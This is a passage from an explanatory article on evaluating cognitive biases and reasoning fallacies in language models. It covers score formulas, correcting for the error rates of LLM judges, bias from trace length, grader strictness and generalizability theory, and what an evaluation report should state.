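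Results also differ between items that test the same bias. Kraishan's five items on loss aversion gave such different results that the 95% interval for their average ran from −0.914 to +0.031. Adding items would have narrowed this interval, but running the same items more times would have made little difference.

Harder tasks can make a bias stronger. In a 2025 COLING conference paper, Mina and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of datasets on models of different sizes, with and without training to follow instructions. Complexity contributed to stronger effects for some of the four biases studied, but not all. In the software dilemmas of Sovrano and colleagues, decisions also flipped most often on complex tasks.

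Mina and colleagues also found that earlier work had blamed common token bias, a preference for frequent words, for some shifts that actually came from the order of the options. Two evaluators could therefore observe the same behaviour and report it under different biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, describes similar tests that left out common token bias. The effects were smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But the tests used only one dataset for each kind of bias, so the results may not hold for harder tasks.

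Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement about anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. It also cites a third, in which stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the number. The paper's own experiments present the same number either as randomly generated or as coming from a reliable source. This matters because following a reliable source may be sensible. Background detail in the prompt can also matter, as it did in the tests by Knipper and colleagues.

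Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that doesn't answer. In the search experiments by Xiao and Yu, several models declined to choose in most of the anchoring trials, and the main analysis counted this as not adopting the wrong answer. Suppose a model declines 80 times out of 100, answers correctly 10 times and gives the anchored wrong answer 10 times. Its error rate is 10% across all trials, but 50% across the trials it answered.

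### Signed and absolute scores

Signed scores are positive when a model's answers shift the way people's do and negative when they shift the opposite way, so they can cancel out when averaged. If a model scores +0.3 for anchoring and −0.3 for framing, its signed average is zero, even though irrelevant wording changed its answers in both tests. The average of the absolute values is 0.3.

Opposite changes can cancel out in accuracy scores in the same way. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, measured how much accuracy changed when they added a biased remark to a question. If the remark makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change. An average can also make a common problem look small. The average shifts in the *CogBias* judgement tests were all below 8 percentage points, but Huang and colleagues counted 19.8%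 of responses as biased.

Absolute scores avoid this cancellation, but they also count random variation as bias. In Malberg and colleagues' study, the program that chose options at random had an average absolute score of 0.54, worse than all 20 language models, which scored between 0.32 and 0.41. The formula gives about the same average, 65 ÷ 121, for any two random choices from 11 options numbered 0 to 10.

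Repeated runs reduce this problem if the evaluator averages them before taking the absolute value. Suppose a model has no bias, but random variation gives its measured shifts a standard deviation of 0.10. Its average absolute score will be about 0.08, or about 0.04 with four times as many runs. Evaluators can estimate the score that random variation alone produces by running the control prompt twice and scoring the difference as if one copy were the treated version.

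Scores also differ because the formulas divide the shift in answers by different amounts. In the earlier budget example, the question about 87% moved the average allocation from 32% to 57%. Kraishan's formula divides this 25-point shift by the length of the scale, 100, which gives 0.25. Malberg and colleagues divide it by the larger answer, 57, which gives 0.44. Their method also counts a move from 10% to 20% as larger than one from 80% to 90%.

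Some formulas treat the wrong behaviour as ideal. *CogBias* scores how far a model's choices are independent of the order of the options as

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first-option choices − 0.5|

But many questions have more than two options, so a model unaffected by their order would pick the first option only 36.8% of the time and score 0.74. A model biased towards the first option enough to pick it half the time would score a perfect 1.

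### What the grader misses and what it wrongly flags

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces and 100 of them contain a fallacy. Three graders with different sensitivity and specificity would report very different rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Fallacious traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 6.9% |
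| 0.95 | 0.75 | 95 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 32.0% |

The last grader catches the most fallacies, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If one company used the second grader and a competitor used the third, the competitor's model would appear to have more than four times the fallacy rate, even if the true rate for both models were 10%.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

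true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the third grader, this gives (0.32 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. The result for the other two graders is also 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled traces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the first grader's error rates are estimated from 100 fallacious and 300 sound traces, the corrected 10% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. Grading a million traces instead of 1,000 would still leave a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way, because the error rates would come from the same 400 labels.

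### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the reference labels are right. Suppose Anna labels 100 of the 1,000 traces as fallacious and the first grader flags 90 of them. Ben reads "always" more charitably and accepts 40 of Anna's 100 as sound, leaving 60 fallacious traces, of which the grader flags 54. By Anna's labels, the grader's specificity is 0.95 and the corrected rate is 10%. By Ben's, the specificity is 0.914 and the corrected rate is 6%. Both calculations are correct, but they don't show whose labels are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explicitly assumes that people agree or have already resolved their disagreements.

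The grader's error rates must also be measured on material similar to what it will grade. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 on short examples but only 0.90 on long traces. If 10% of the long traces contain a fallacy, the grader will report 18%, and correcting that figure with the specificity from the short examples will give 15%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and had to assume the same rates when correcting the results for 65,704 pairs.

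A judge's error rates can differ between the models it is used to compare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made this worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

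The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so small mistakes become large ones when the sum is close to 1. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the error but left an interval too wide to be useful, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

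The correction can also give an impossible result when the reported rate is very low. If a grader with a specificity of 0.95 reports 3%, the corrected rate is −2.4%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI agent's conversations. In one case the judge reported no defects, which revealed almost nothing about how many there were. The paper also warns against mixing units, because its sensitivity figure was for kinds of defect and the reported rate was for turns in a conversation. Likewise, a grader's sensitivity to faulty steps can't be used to correct the share of traces that contain a fault.

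### Longer traces collect more false flags

Trace length can distort a comparison between models because a longer trace gives the grader more chances to flag a sound step by mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one step in about 64% of sound 50-step traces but only 18% of sound 10-step ones. A model that writes out more of its reasoning could therefore have more than three times as many traces flagged as a model that writes out less, even if neither made a mistake.

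But false flags may come in groups. If the grader always flagged five neighbouring steps together, a 2% false-flag rate per step would affect only 18% of sound 50-step traces. So evaluators need to measure false flags on whole traces of realistic length.

Dividing the number of flags by the number of steps removes most of the penalty for length, but it rewards padding. A trace with one real fallacy in 10 steps has an error rate of 10%. If the model adds 40 trivial steps, the rate falls to 2%, although the fallacy is still there. Reporting errors per trace and per step, along with the typical number of steps, lets readers see this effect.

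Length can also raise a score, particularly when a judge gives an overall mark. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated LLM judges that favoured longer answers. The judges' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed all the usual checks for agreement. But a separate test for length showed that, relative to the human scores, it rose by 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of extra length.

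### Strict graders and graders that reorder the models

Two graders can disagree about every score but still agree on which model is best. In this example, three graders report the share of fallacious traces from the same three models:

| Grader | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Carla | 20% | 15% | 10% |

Ben scores every model 10 points lower than Anna does, so both rank Model A first. Carla has the same average as Anna but ranks the models in the opposite order. Statisticians call this an interaction between grader and model. It could arise if Anna penalises hasty generalisations, which Model C often makes, while Carla penalises appeals to authority, which Model A often makes.

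Ben's strictness does no harm if he grades all three models. But if he graded only Model A and Anna graded the others, Model A would score 20%, the same as Model C and worse than Model B. Comparing two published scores from different graders carries the same risk.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Ideally, every grader grades every model on every item. The analysis then splits the variation into differences between models, items and graders, the interactions between them, and whatever is left over. For ranking models, the reliability of the average score is

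reliability = M ÷ (M + MI ÷ i + MG ÷ g + R ÷ (i × g))

Here M is the variance between models, MI is the interaction between models and items, MG is the interaction between models and graders, and R is the leftover variance. The test has i items and g graders. Grader strictness doesn't appear because it affects all the models equally.

Suppose M is 4, MI is 20, MG is 2 and R is 40. With one grader and 50 items, the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 0.4 + 2 + 0.8), or 0.56. Using 1,000 items raises it only to 0.66, and no number of items can raise it above 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.67, because that one grader's preferences still affect the scores. With three graders and 50 items, the reliability is 0.75.

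Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit with 350,000 judgements of general answer quality. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the highest reliability possible with one judge was 0.60, based on how much a panel of nine judges disagreed. It rose to 0.80 when the calculation included only the panel's six current models, so the limit depends partly on which judges an evaluator considers acceptable. With one judge and 30 items, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement in the published results Anand collected was 0.28 points.

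Changing the scoring method improved reliability more than adding items did. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on matched questions took three judges with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, but 18 with a generic rubric. Having the judge choose between two answers raised the limit on a single judge's reliability to 0.986, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

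In Kishore's simulated example, rerunning the same judge improved reliability less than using different judges and prompts. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt had a reliability of 0.93, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but the figure for a single rating fell to 0.74 when the analysis also allowed for other suitable judges and prompt wordings. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while two prompts with each of two judges raised it to 0.88 at a lower cost. These figures are for ranking individual answers, so an evaluator who wants to rank models needs an analysis like Anand's.

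Strictness can also change from one task to another. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human raters, an LLM and a trained scoring program. The variance due to strictness was 0.249 on one task and 6.343 on another, and the interaction between raters and scenarios rose from 0.008 to 0.129. An adjustment for strictness based on one task may therefore be badly wrong on another.

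### The AI Security Institute's framework

Generalizability theory shows how much graders differ in general. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, developed a framework that also estimates how each grader differs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a type of regression that predicts each score from the grader, the model, the item and other features. For graders who mark each trace as fallacious or sound, one version would be

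log-odds of a flag = baseline + model + grader + item + (grader × model) + b × length

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. Ben's strictness would appear in the grader term. Carla's preference for Model C would appear in the interaction, as would an LLM judge's preference for its own traces. The coefficient b estimates whether longer traces get more flags. Evaluators should interpret it cautiously, because longer traces may contain more real fallacies, and adjusting for length would then hide a real difference between models.

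The framework gives a range of plausible values for each effect and can help explain why agreement is low. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests the graders disagreed badly. When Dubois and colleagues removed the estimated differences in strictness, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed on which answers were better, but some gave higher scores than others, so retraining them to recognise good answers would not have addressed the problem.

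Both methods need enough graders. Kishore had only three judges, and the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with so few judges can limit the claim to those judges instead of generalising to all LLM judges. Neither method can detect an error that every grader shares.

### What to report with a score

Another evaluator needs the following information to compare a score with one from elsewhere:

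1. **The measure.** The report should state whether the score concerns answers, traces or skill at spotting errors, and include the rubric, with its rule on rejected steps. For traces, it should also state whether graders saw the raw text or a summary.
2. **The test.** It should list the biases, items, prompt wordings, model versions and reasoning settings, the number of runs, and how often the model gave no usable answer.
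3. **The formula.** It should give a signed and an absolute score for each bias in a paired-prompt test, and explain how the evaluator combined them.
4. **The graders.** It should name them, with the exact version and prompt for an LLM judge, and give their sensitivity and specificity for each model tested. It should also state how well the people who supplied the reference labels agreed.
5. **The rates.** It should give both raw and corrected rates, per trace and per step, with the typical trace length.
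6. **The uncertainty.** It should give an interval and state whether it covers the choice of items, the choice of graders and the uncertainty in the graders' error rates.

Many papers leave out much simpler details. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 16.7% to 20.0%, depending on whether people or language models coded the papers, stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

If researchers also publish the traces and individual labels, others can apply a different formula or grader. If two published scores still aren't comparable, the safest option is to run both models on the same items, have the same graders assess all the traces, and report the difference with its own interval. Using several graders matters because a single grader could favour one of the models.
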